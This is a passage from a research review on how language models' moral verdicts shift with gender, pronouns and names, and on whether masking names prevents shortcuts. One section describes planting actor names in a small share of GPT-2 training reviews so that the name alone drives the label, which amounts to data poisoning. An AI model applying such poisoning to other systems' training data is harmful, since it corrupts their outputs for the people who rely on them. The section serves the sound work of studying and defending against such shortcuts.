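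About a third of the posts concern romantic partners, where a swap can also change whether the couple is same-sex. Changing the other party from a man to a woman raised GPT-5 mini's blame rate by 9 points for male posters and 8 for female posters. If the model were reacting to whether the couple was same-sex, the swap should have had opposite effects for men and women, because it makes a man's couple mixed and a woman's same-sex. The effect also remained in all four models when the researchers kept only the 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance, though the multiplier fell to between 2.1 and 4.2. The other party's gender seems to have a real effect that is stronger in romantic conflicts.

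The models also rated female counterparts as more sympathetic, more reasonable and more harmed, by up to about half a point on a ten-point scale. That may be why they blamed the poster more, but a model could equally adjust its ratings to fit its verdict.

Nobody voted on the rewritten posts, so we don't know whether AITA readers' verdicts would have shifted in the same way. Masking names would remove little of the effect, because these posts reveal gender through words such as "she" and "girlfriend".

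### From "I" to "you" to a name

In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) tested smaller changes on more models. They took 550 sentences from the justice part of ETHICS, such as "I deserve a big raise because I bring in lots of clients". They made 26 more versions of each, using "you", "she", "they", a common first name or an added phrase such as "as a woman". Nine models from six families, including Grok, GPT, LLaMA and Gemma, labelled each sentence as fair or unfair.

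The models called sentences about women fair more often than sentences about men, by 2.4 to 14 points. They called sentences about non-binary people fair even more often. The gap between those sentences and sentences about men was about 10 points in GPT-4o mini and 30 in LLaMA 8B, and only the smallest model showed no clear difference. The paper reports the same two non-binary gaps, 29.5 and 19.0 points, for both Grok 4 and LLaMA 8B, so the figures for one of these models are probably wrong.

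Half of the sentences contain a bad reason, such as deserving a pet because one is not responsible, so a model can call sentences about one group fair more often and still judge them less accurately. In five of the models, accuracy was 4 to 9 points higher for women than for non-binary people. The models seem to have accepted more bad reasons from non-binary people.

The wording may cause part of the gap. The third-person sentences mark men and women with just "he" or "she", but the non-binary versions use a phrase such as "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise". This phrase is unusual and draws more attention to identity than "she" does. The comparison is fairer in the first person, where all three groups get an explicit phrase.

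Grammatical person mattered too. All the models called sentences with "you" fair less often than sentences in the third person, by 36 points in LLaMA 3B. Fernandes and colleagues treat the versions as equivalent in meaning, which is debatable. A careful reader might trust "she deserves a raise" more than "I deserve a raise", because it comes from an observer rather than someone with an interest in the matter. That is a reason to treat "I" differently, but it doesn't explain why sentences with "you" were rated fair least often.

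Replacing "she" with a woman's name made little difference to the share of sentences called fair, which changed by about 2 points in Grok 4. Bajaj and colleagues found that 12% to 14% of answers changed when they replaced one name with another. The two results are compatible because a name can change many individual verdicts in both directions and leave the overall share the same. This may have happened with Lauren and Ruth.

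### Delphi on the rights of different groups

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on statements about whole groups instead of swapping a person in a story. They combined 213 identities with 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone should have all of these rights, and counted any output that disagreed with a statement as bias.

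Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The rate was 6.07% for socioeconomic groups, mostly poor, homeless and lower-class people but also rich ones, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%. Many of the disagreements may therefore have been descriptions of the rights people have rather than opinions about the rights they should have. For example, denying that people in North Korea have a certain right may be an accurate description of their situation.

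The researchers also trained a second version, Delphi+, on people's judgements of questions that Delphi got wrong on its public website. Delphi+ had failure rates of 0.7% for the original wording and 0.1% for "should".

These figures look better than Delphi's public reception would suggest. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors found it relatively easy to get racist and sexist verdicts from the site, which added a disclaimer within days. The visitors were looking for failures and shared the worst ones, so we can't tell from their examples how often Delphi gave such verdicts. But agreeing that women have a right to education is an easy test, and Delphi's training data included material meant to counter prejudice. The zero for gender doesn't rule out an effect like the one in the AITA study, where gender influences verdicts on people's conduct even when no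 one mentions rights.

### Where the effects come from

A name or gender can influence a verdict because it happened to correlate with one label in the training set, because the model learned a stereotype in pretraining, or because it learned about a particular person or character. A correlation in one dataset should affect only models trained on that dataset, whereas a stereotype should appear in many models and apply to a whole group. Information about a particular person should affect verdicts for that person's name but not for similar names.

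The three studies of gender and pronouns prompted models without fine-tuning them for the task, so a correlation peculiar to one moral dataset is unlikely to explain the results. Stereotypes learned in pretraining are a better explanation, since models from different companies are biased in the same direction. Psychologists have long found that people also tend to evaluate women more favourably than men, and the models may have learned this from human writing. Fernandes and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models could associate non-binary people with fairness because texts about them often discuss equality and inclusion. Later training, in which developers reward a model for careful answers about certain groups, could produce the same pattern.

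### Names planted in film reviews

The best evidence on correlations in a training set comes from sentiment analysis, not from moral judgement. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to label excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another actor's name into some negative ones. To test the model, they put each name into both positive and negative reviews.

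With the planted names in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, the classifier's accuracy changed as follows.

| Test reviews | Original name | "Positive" actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

A name associated with the wrong label lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier relied almost entirely on that name and misclassified every review that named the wrong actor. As with other shortcuts, an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

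The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads, which are parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. These heads, in the late layers, focused on the actor's name and pushed the output towards a label regardless of the rest of the review. Switching them off reduced the average loss from 30 points to 6.

Names in real datasets rarely predict a label perfectly, so Eshuijs and colleagues also tried a weaker correlation, in which each name appeared in about 25 reviews (0.1%) and 80% of those had the expected label. The loss was 4 points. Chance alone could produce a correlation this strong. In a moral dataset with two equally common labels and 300 names, each in 25 scenarios, we would expect about one name to have the same label in at least 20 of them.

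How likely a classifier is to rely on names depends on the dataset's design. In Moral Stories, the same character performs both the moral and the immoral action, so names appear about equally often with each label and do little to help a classifier predict it. A collection of separate anecdotes doesn't have this balance built in. The film-review result shows that a small classifier can learn to associate a name with a label from very few examples, but it doesn't show that any moral-judgement classifier has done so.

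### Foxes, wolves and other stock characters

Fables can test whether models rely on their associations with a character. Foxes in fables are usually cunning and wolves are usually wicked, so a model might choose a moral based on the animals and ignore the plot. For *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) collected 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition, and asked models to pick the right moral from five options. One wrong option is the moral of another fable with similar characters. If no other fable had the same animals, they looked for close relatives, such as a jackal for a fox.

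Ten of the 11 models chose the similar-character moral between 1.5% and 4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 12.9% of the time, but it was wrong on 66% of the fables, and an even spread of those errors over the four wrong options would have put each at 16.5%. GPT-4o was wrong 16% of the time and chose the similar-character moral 1.6% of the time, which is also less than an even share. Most models more often chose the other wrong options, which don't depend on names or characters in the same way.

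Marcuzzo and colleagues also replaced characters in the fables themselves, for example by turning a mouse into a rat. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.2% for GPT-4o and from 73.6% to 72.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, so neither model can have depended much on the exact animals. But the models had probably read most of these fables in training, and the fable of the mountain that gives birth to a mouse is still easy to recognise when the mouse becomes a rat. The test also involves animals and the lesson of a story, so it is only indirect evidence about how a model would judge an act by a famous person.

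## How are names masked or anonymised, and does it prevent shortcuts?

If a classifier has linked certain names with certain verdicts, an obvious remedy is to remove them. Anonymisation is the general term for removing or replacing details that identify people. Name masking replaces each name with a placeholder such as [PERSON], and pseudonymisation replaces it with another ordinary name. On several tasks unrelated to morality, masking has improved classifiers' performance on text from new sources, usually while slightly reducing it on text from familiar ones. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether masking does the same for moral verdicts.

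### From names to placeholders

A masking program works in four steps:

1. Find the names. Most programs use a named-entity recogniser, a model trained to mark the names of people, places and organisations.
2. Link the mentions of each person, so that "John Smith" and "John" count as one man.
3. Replace every mention, giving each person the same replacement throughout the text.
4. Treat new texts in exactly the same way at test time.

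Linking different forms of a person's name is easy to do badly. Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, link names that are spelled alike, which is enough to join "John" to "John Smith". Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, don't link variants of a name, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually get different placeholders. In a moral scenario, this could hide a broken promise, such as when Mr Harris promises to drive a neighbour to hospital and Tom Harris, the same man, stays in bed.

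Masking at test time matters because a classifier fine-tuned only on placeholders has not been trained to ignore real names. If "Lauren" appears in a new text, whatever the network learned about that name in pretraining can still affect its judgement.

The network also has to learn what the placeholders mean, since it has rarely or never encountered them before. In *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019) gave each numbered person placeholder a vector close to that of the word "person", with a little random noise to distinguish the placeholders. Prompted models get no such training. The program masks the question and restores the real names if the answer contains placeholders.

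### One quarrel in four versions

Suppose a dataset contains the scenario "Anna broke Ben's laptop. Ben made Anna pay for the repair." Most people would find Ben's demand fair. The table shows what a classifier would receive under four ways of handling the names.

| Treatment | Text |
|---|---|
| Generic placeholder | [PERSON] broke [PERSON]'s laptop. [PERSON] made [PERSON] pay for the repair. |
| Numbered placeholders | [PERSON_1] broke [PERSON_2]'s laptop. [PERSON_2] made [PERSON_1] pay for the repair. |
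| Pseudonyms | Claire broke David's laptop. David made Claire pay for the repair. |
| Random names, first pass through the data | Priya broke Omar's laptop. Omar made Priya pay for the repair. |
| Random names, second pass | Grace broke Luis's laptop. Luis made Grace pay for the repair. |

Now suppose that Anna broke the laptop and then made Ben pay. That is plainly unfair, but the generic placeholder removes the information about who wronged whom, so the text is identical to that of the first scenario. If the dataset contains both scenarios, any classifier will get exactly one of them right. The best it can do is give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 on each scenario.

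Numbered placeholders avoid this problem here only because the scenario repeats the names. Many writers would put "He made her pay for the repair". Readers of the original can tell that "he" is Ben, since Ben is usually a man's name. With [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2], nothing in the text shows which of them is the man, so readers again can't tell who made whom pay. A program can prevent this by replacing the pronouns with the right placeholders before it removes the names, but linking pronouns to names takes a more capable method than matching similar spellings.

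Numbering can also introduce a new cue. If the program numbers people in order of appearance, [PERSON_1] will usually be the person whose conduct is in question, and a classifier might learn to predict that [PERSON_1] is at fault regardless of what happened. Shuffling the numbers during training removes that pattern.

Pseudonyms keep the text natural and, if the new names match the old ones in gender, keep the pronouns clear. *Improving Generalization in Coreference Resolution via Adversarial Training* (2019) shows how to choose them, although it is about deciding which words refer to the same person, not morality. Its program took surnames from the 1990 US census and first names from a list that gives the share of men with each name. It then excluded every name in the training data, so a model could not have learned anything about the new names from that data.

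Replacing every "Anna" in a collection with "Claire" does little to prevent shortcuts. If Anna appeared mostly in scenarios labelled "wrong", Claire will now appear mostly in those scenarios. The program therefore has to choose the replacement separately for each text.

Drawing random names afresh on every pass goes further. Suppose "Lauren" appears in 25 training scenarios and 20 of them carry the label "wrong". In the original data,

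p(wrong | Lauren) = 20/25 = 80%

When names are assigned at random, p(wrong | name) equals p(wrong) on average for every name. In any single pass through the training data, some names will still appear more often with one label by chance, but these names will differ from pass to pass. At test time, the program can draw several sets of names for the same text and average the predicted probabilities. The spread between draws shows how much the names still affect the prediction.

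Shuffled placeholders go back at least to 2015, when Hermann and colleagues used them for reading comprehension, a precedent that Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Hermann's team replaced the names in news stories with markers and reshuffled the markers for each example, so that a model had to find its answer in the story instead of relying on what it had learned about famous people. Collections of commonsense knowledge use placeholders for a different reason. ATOMIC (2019), for example, describes everyday events involving "PersonX" and "PersonY" because its entries are meant to apply to anyone.

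### Names in moral datasets

No known moral dataset masks names to prevent a shortcut, though one may exist. The closest study is about politics. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) collected 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and replaced the leaders' and parties' names with placeholders. They then had a language model, gpt-oss-20b, react to the posts as hundreds of invented people. Half of the invented people who judged each post were based on moral foundations theory and half on a map of cultural values.

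Each invented person judged the same anonymised post four times, once with no author and once each under the names of the leaders Pedro Sánchez, Alberto Núñez Feijóo and Santiago Abascal. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), Sánchez's or Núñez Feijóo's name lowered support by 0.10 and Abascal's by 0.19. The names therefore affected reactions to identical words. But Yeste and colleagues masked the posts to vary the author, not to train a classifier, and they measured support for a political message rather than judgements of somebody's conduct.

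Other moral studies insert names or mask something other than names. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2024) inserts first names into ETHICS items to look for bias. *Extended Japanese Commonsense Morality Dataset with Masked Token and Label Enhancement* (2024) masks and replaces the phrase that decides the verdict. From a pair of sentences about giving a 19-year-old an alcoholic or a nonalcoholic drink, it generates others about giving them sweets, a book or a cigarette. This targets shortcuts based on the rest of the sentence, which stays the same while the label changes.

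Much of the moral data also contains few names to mask. "I kicked my dog" has none, and people on AITA tend to write "my sister" rather than her name. Moral Stories does contain names, but they are already balanced between the two labels, so masking should matter most in a collection of separate anecdotes about named people.

### Generic or numbered placeholders?

All the direct tests of masking come from tasks other than moral judgement. Sage and Greco studied political evasion, where a classifier decides whether a US president's answer to an interviewer is clear, ambivalent or a refusal to reply. They suspected that names led models to draw on general knowledge instead of the wording of the answer, so they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with the original names, with every name replaced by [PERSON], and with numbered placeholders. Suntwal and colleagues studied fact verification, where a model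 decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. They trained on FEVER, a dataset whose evidence comes from Wikipedia, and tested on a dataset from a competition called the Fake News Challenge (FNC).

In the most recent comparison, *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of hiding names and other details in prompts to GPT-4o mini. One of their three tests was MuSR, which measures multi-step reasoning about long stories. They use "pseudonymisation" to mean masking with numbered placeholders, such as "<LOC>-1" for London.

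| Test (none is moral) | No masking | Generic placeholder | Numbered placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, same source (Sage and Greco) | 58.5 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Fact verification, FEVER to FEVER (Suntwal and colleagues) | 83.4 | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| Fact verification, FEVER to FNC | 48.9 | 46.3 | 53.6 |
| Fact verification, FNC to FEVER | about 41 | 35.7 | 46.5 |
| Long stories, GPT-4o mini (Deußer and colleagues) | 70 or 73 | 58 | 70 |

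The evasion scores are macro-F1, and the paper by Deußer and colleagues gives two different figures for the unmasked stories.

Numbered placeholders scored much higher than the generic one in every row except the first. On fact verification, they lowered the score by about a point on familiar data and raised it by about five on the other dataset, as we would expect if names had been acting as a shortcut. In an early experiment, Suntwal and colleagues had found that 31 of 34 statements containing "American author" had the same label. Generic placeholders lowered the score in both directions of transfer, and deleting the names lowered it even more. Part of the gain from numbering may come instead from the numbers making it obvious when a claim and its evidence mention the same thing.

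Sage and Greco's result is weaker evidence against masking than it looks. They tested on 308 answers from the same collection as the training data, so any link between a name and a label would still help the classifier. The differences they found are also about as large as the variation between their three training runs. They note that masking might still help with speakers or sources absent from the training data, and leave that test to future work.

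For the long stories, redaction (the same blank for every detail, whether a person or a place) did worst, with a score of 52. With 375 questions, chance could move each score by about five points, too little to explain such large gaps. Scoring may explain some of them, because the evaluation program expected answers with the real names restored, and nobody can tell which person a bare [PERSON] stood for. The program may have marked some correct answers wrong.

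Deußer and colleagues also ran five models on eleven benchmarks with numbered placeholders. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence that is probably the closest of the eleven to moral judgement, no model lost more than two points. On a benchmark that requires models to answer questions from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini fell from 80 to 32. Numbered placeholders therefore seem to do little harm on tasks about how people treat each other, but a lot when the names are part of the answer.

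### Does masking help on new sources?

Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2019), in *Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns*, trained BERT to distinguish sentences written by suspected Russian influence accounts on Reddit from sentences written by random users. Replacing each name with a tag giving the type of name lowered accuracy only from 74.1% to 72.7%. They then tested both versions on ordinary users, none of whom should have been flagged.

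| Ordinary users wrongly flagged | No masking | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Native Russian speakers | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Native English speakers | 38.8% | 36.1% |

Masking cut the gap between the two groups from 25 points to about 8. The unmasked classifier would have done better on an ordinary test, although masking made the classifier much fairer to people outside the training data. The remaining gap must come from something other than the masked names, perhaps grammar and word choice. Most of the names were not people's, and the ten most frequent included the US, Russia, ISIS and Bitcoin, so the result is as much about topics as about individuals.

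Associations between names and labels also go out of date. In *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021) found that 98% of the uses of "donald trump" in a set of COVID-19 posts were in posts labelled fake. In headlines from 2007 to 2015, "barack obama" was the name most strongly associated with that label. A classifier that learned either association would be misled by news from a period when it no longer held.

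They compared several kinds of masking on four fake-news datasets. When BERT was trained and tested on the same dataset, it was most accurate without masking in three of the four, usually by a few points at most. When a classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on another, deleting all names was at least as good as leaving them in for nine of the 12 combinations. The largest gains were on the COVID-19 posts, where a classifier trained on the older headlines scored 53.0% without masking and between 66% and 69% with masking. On celebrity news, however, most kinds of masking lowered the same classifier's accuracy, in one case from 66% to 52%.

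Results elsewhere are also mixed. *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* (2021) trained BERT to decide whether two texts have the same author, and replacing names with their type significantly improved transfer to other collections. *Simpler becomes Harder* (2024) tested whether a classifier gives the same answer when a sentence is rewritten in simpler language. Replacing every name with "NAME" made answers more stable when classifying fake news and emotions but less stable when classifying topics, probably because the sentences became ambiguous.

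Masking names can stop a prompted model from filling gaps in a text from memory. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models short texts about people with famous names, such as one about joining a choir, and asked for the person's occupation. The texts did not mention it, so the right answer was that it could not be known. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used the famous name than when it used an invented one. Replacing the name with [PERSON] reduced this difference to zero. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed no such effect even with the famous names.

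Something similar happens with gene names. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, edited biological data so that it supported a different answer from the accepted one. AI agents followed the edited data in 58% of runs when they could see the gene names and in 93% when they couldn't. A model could make the same kind of mistake in a moral verdict on a famous person by judging the person's reputation instead of the act described, but neither study tested that.

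### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study that trains a moral-judgement classifier with and without name masking and compares the two on out-of-distribution data. Such a study would need a training collection of separate anecdotes about named people and a second collection from another source, with comparable labels. Researchers would fine-tune the same model on the original texts and on each of the four treatments in the table about Anna and Ben, then apply the same treatment to both test sets. If M and U stand for accuracy with and without masking, the quantity of interest is

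(M_new − U_new) − (M_familiar − U_familiar)

Replacing people's names with their office or occupation lowered the accuracy of the fake-news classifier trained on old headlines by 0.6 points on familiar data but raised it by 15.9 points on the COVID-19 posts, a difference of 16.5 points. On celebrity news, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, 6.4 more than on familiar data. Testing on one new source is therefore not enough to show whether masking names helps a classifier transfer. The changes on familiar and new data are also worth reading separately, since the difference alone doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell on either.

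| Familiar data | New source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slight fall | Rise | Names were a shortcut |
| No change | No change | The classifier hardly used names |
| Fall | Fall | Masking removed something the verdict depends on |

Several controls would make the result easier to trust, starting with a check that masking has worked. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found that a simple scan for the names of the possible answers could solve many court cases, because the answer was in the text. Before measuring how masking those names affected language models, it confirmed that the scan did no better on the masked text than always choosing the most common answer. In one set of cases, the scan's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 51.2%. In another, the scan had solved 84% of cases before masking, yet the median model lost only 1.1 points after it. A moral study could similarly train a classifier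 on the names alone and check that its success disappears after masking.

Masking also damages the text, which might change how a model learns regardless of which words are masked. A fair comparison would mask an equal number of ordinary words in another copy of the training data. When Cohen and colleagues ran controls of this kind, masking names helped their models consistently, while masking random words helped only marginally.

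The study would also need many training runs, since Karpov and colleagues found that the same model's score can vary widely from one run to another. The number of test items matters less. If two classifiers disagree on a share *d* of *n* items, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(d/n). With 2,000 items and disagreement on 10% of them, that is 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 2 points. The annotators of the first collection should relabel part of the second, so that a difference in moral opinion isn't mistaken for a failure to transfer.

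### Names that the program misses

Cohen and colleagues used one of the best available recognisers, but a manual check of 50 documents suggested that it missed 10% to 13% of the names and other entities in their texts. If a scenario mentions somebody four times and the program has a 13% chance of missing each mention, at least one mention stays unmasked in 43% of cases (1 − 0.87⁴). This calculation assumes that misses are independent, but a program that misses an unusual name once will probably miss it again.

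According to Cohen and colleagues, the missed names are more likely to be rare, which limits the damage. But at a miss rate of 13%, a name that appears in 3% of training texts would still appear in about 0.4% of all training texts after masking. In the film-review experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, planting names in 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to cause large errors. Masking at test time would hide most later appearances of the name.

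Recognisers also make stranger mistakes. The one Crothers and colleagues used classified a smiling emoticon as a person and "Trump" as an organisation, so a program that masked only people would have left "Trump" in the text.

Masking systems miss some groups' names more often than others. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, put thousands of names into 32 sentences from customer-service chats, such as "The response is signed" followed by a name, and ran three masking systems on them. The table gives the percentage of first names that each system missed. The first two rows compare names that are about equally common in the US population, and the last two use the names of children born in New York.

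| Names associated with | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 38.2 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| White people | 25.3 | 18.6 | 25.8 |
| Black people (New York) | 28.9 | 56.3 | 32.6 |
| White people (New York) | 26.9 | 29.2 | 25.9 |

Which group's names are missed most often depends on the system and the data. In another set of names, Amazon's system missed Hispanic names most often and Google's missed white names most often. All three systems did better on the full names of members of Congress, missing 7% to 13%. They had difficulty with short names and with names that are also ordinary words, such as "In", "Young" and "Egypt". Length did not explain the whole gap between groups, because the systems missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than white names of the same length.

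In a moral dataset, masking that misses more of one group's names than another's could be worse than no masking in one respect. If the program hides nearly all of one group's names but only half of another's, the names left in the text come mostly from the second group. A classifier could then learn to use the presence of a real name instead of a placeholder as a clue to which group somebody belongs to.

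### Clues that remain without the name

Even perfect name masking would leave pronouns and gendered words such as "girlfriend". In Wang and Song's study, all three models identified gender with 100% accuracy from masked text that included pronouns. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy was only 85.9% with the names in place. Masking names therefore does not hide gender when pronouns remain, and may even make it easier to identify.

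Replacing every "he" and "she" with "they" would hide more, but in a story about two people it can be unclear who "they" is. Fernandes and colleagues had a related problem when they changed the pronouns in ETHICS sentences, so if a sentence mentioned two people of the same gender, they replaced one of the pronouns with a name or a role word. Cohen and colleagues left pronouns in because pronouns are too basic a part of language to remove.

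Context can also identify people. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country, which identifies Barack Obama without naming him. Yeste and colleagues found that a post speaking for the Spanish government could only be by Sánchez, whatever name they put on it. A search for such phrases marked 46% of their posts as implausible under at least one of the three names, and it missed many others.

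Placeholders can also cause errors because they are unusual text. Asked which country in "<LOC>-4" has the most Nobel laureates in science, one model in the study by Deußer and colleagues answered with an invented placeholder, "<COUNTRY NAME>". Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymised and asking it to do its best made no consistent difference. Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by pretraining models from scratch on masked text. One of these, with 1.7 billion parameters, could answer only 3.9% of a set of factual questions from memory, compared with 34.7% for a normal model, but it did better than the normal model when the facts were in the text (48.5% against 43.2%). Pretraining from scratch takes far more computing than fine-tuning, and the study did not test moral judgement.

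### When identity matters

A name rarely makes an act right or wrong, but masking it can hide facts about the person that do. Suppose a text names a president and reports that he gave a contract to his brother's firm. The reason to object is that he holds public office, but once his name is replaced with [PERSON_1], he could be a small business owner, who may hire whoever he likes. Yeste and colleagues similarly kept the names of politicians other than the three leaders because many posts, especially about corruption, would have had little content without them.

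Murayama and colleagues used the public database Wikidata to replace people's names with the office they held, or with their occupation if they had held none. Barack Obama in a 2015 article and Donald Trump in a 2020 article both became "President of the United States". When the classifier was trained on old headlines and tested on the COVID-19 posts, it scored 68.9% with these labels and 68.0% with generic tags, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the names. After training on celebrity news, it scored 72.4% on the same posts with these labels and 56.8% with generic tags, but deleting all names scored higher than either, at 76.3%. Fake news detection is an imperfect guide to moral judgement, because a person's office matters less to whether a story is true than to whether an act is an abuse of power.

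Stories about private life often state a person's role, and name masking leaves it in. The scenarios in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) mention 124 different occupations a total of 179 times. Keeping the role is useful when the job creates a duty, as when a doctor walks past an injured stranger. But it can also create a new shortcut if most of the landlords in a dataset happen to be greedy.

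Anonymisation can also hide relationships. The anonymiser that Deußer and colleagues used replaced "his wife" in a question about infertility with the invented name "Azalea Kahler". The change may not matter much there, but in a moral scenario it could turn a man who hides his debts from his wife into one who hides them from an acquaintance. A safer program would replace the name with a placeholder that includes the relevant facts, such as "[PERSON_1, a judge]" or "[PERSON_2, the judge's brother]". Somebody would still have to decide which facts are relevant, which is partly a moral judgement.

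## Do current large language models still depend on such cues?

Recent language models still change their moral verdicts over details unrelated to anyone's conduct, such as the label in front of an option or an earlier mention of an unpleasant smell. The effects are largest in small or older models, and researchers have run few of these tests on the strongest ones.

A prompted model can't learn shortcuts from a benchmark's training examples, but its original training data may have included the benchmark and its labels. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence and found that 66 used a fixed set of test cases, which may be in newer models' training data. Memorised answers, like shortcuts, raise a model's score without helping it on new cases.

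A prompted model also has to work out from the prompt what kind of answer to give, so its score can depend on how the question is asked.

### Recent scores

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 and two open-weight models to reason in four steps and then give a verdict. They drew 400 items from each of three datasets. The ETHICS sample has 100 items from each of four parts of the dataset and leaves out commonsense morality. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

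| | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 98.8 | 74.8 | 49.9 |
| Social Chemistry (five-point scale) | 51.9 | 56.8 | 50.2 |
| ETHICS, all four parts | 67.4 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| – Deontology | 84.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| – Justice | 73.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| – Utilitarianism | 72.7 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| – Virtue | 40.0 | 24.0 | 28.3 |

GPT-5's 98.8% on Moral Stories is less impressive because the model sees both actions and picks the better one, which is easier than judging a single action. Huang and colleagues themselves call the dataset trivially easy for language models. Qwen's 49.9% is about what guessing would give. Since the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini got all 100 items right in a pilot study, the format of Qwen's answers seems a more likely cause than an inability to tell the actions apart.

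The overall ETHICS scores mean little because two of the four parts are badly unbalanced. All the sampled utilitarianism items have the same correct answer, so always giving that answer would score 100%. Always answering that the trait does not apply would score 88.3% on the virtue items, but all three models scored far lower because they too often marked traits as applying. A fine-tuned classifier learns from its training data that most of the traits don't fit, but GPT-5's prompt doesn't include this information. Its score of 40% may therefore reflect an unfamiliar labelling convention more than poor judgement.

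On deontology and justice alone, the three models average between 74.5% and 78.5%. Rodionov and colleagues reported 96% for GPT-4 on justice items from the Hard Test. GPT-5 is unlikely to be worse than its predecessor, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the samples or how the researchers read the answers.

Other results in the study also suggest that the set-up matters. GPT-5 got 30% of 100 Social Chemistry items right in the pilot and 51.9% in the main study, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. On 100 commonsense items from ETHICS it scored 82%, below the 90% of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. But the scoring program searched for keywords and couldn't interpret Reddit-style verdicts such as "NTA" (not the asshole), so GPT-5's true score on the ETHICS items may be higher.

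In a separate experiment, six OpenAI models were 53.8% accurate when they answered freely and 60.8% accurate when they wrote out their reasoning step by step. This gain disappeared when they also had to stick to a single ethical theory.

All three datasets are older than the models, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether the models had memorised them. Even GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so none of these scores comes from the newest models.

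### Labels without human labels

If a model learned moral distinctions in its original training, it should be able to sort situations into "wrong" and "not wrong" without seeing any human labels. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this in January 2026 by applying an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization to four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as chatbots.

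The algorithm looks for the set of labels that the model itself finds most coherent:

1. Give a few situations random labels.
2. Pick a situation and let the model propose a label for it, given the other situations and their current labels.
3. Repair any contradictions, such as "A is more pleasant than B" together with "B is more pleasant than A".
4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
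5. Repeat.

The score is

Σ log p(label | situation, all other labelled situations) − a penalty for contradictions

Suppose "I kicked my dog" and "I mocked my sister" are both labelled "wrong". The model might then give "wrong" a probability of 0.9 for "I hit my brother". Choosing that label would add −0.11 to the score, whereas "not wrong" would add −2.30. The search therefore favours labels that the model can predict from one another.

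On commonsense morality, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% and Mistral-7B's from 67% to 96%. On deontology and justice, Llama-3.1-70B rose from just under 80% to about 94%. The gains on utilitarianism were smaller, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 52% to 60%. On the Norm Bank, all four models reached at least 81%, outperforming prompted chatbot versions of the same models.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have much of the ability to make moral judgements. This fits the earlier finding that a smaller version of Delphi needed only a tiny part of the Norm Bank to match most of its labels.

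However, the models could still be relying on shortcuts. The algorithm favours labels that are easy to predict from one another, and a surface cue can also make labels predictable. If most of the wrong acts in a sample are described in harsh words, labelling by harshness is coherent and mostly correct. The models may also have memorised the labels. Mistral-7B's 96% is higher than the 93.9% agreement between the original labels and those of Indian annotators, which is remarkable for a small model that supposedly had no access to the labels.

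A third test shows how coherence can help for reasons unrelated to moral knowledge. The method cut the average error rate from 12.0% to 4.1% on the human rights statements first used to test Delphi. But the correct response to all of them is to agree, which gives an advantage to a method that favours uniform answers.

### Changing the labels of the options

Some prompted models respond more to how the options are presented than to what they describe. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave models dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The model chooses between two outcomes, such as the deaths of three elderly pedestrians or three younger passengers. They changed details of the prompt that shouldn't matter and counted how often the model chose a different outcome. The table gives the results as percentages.

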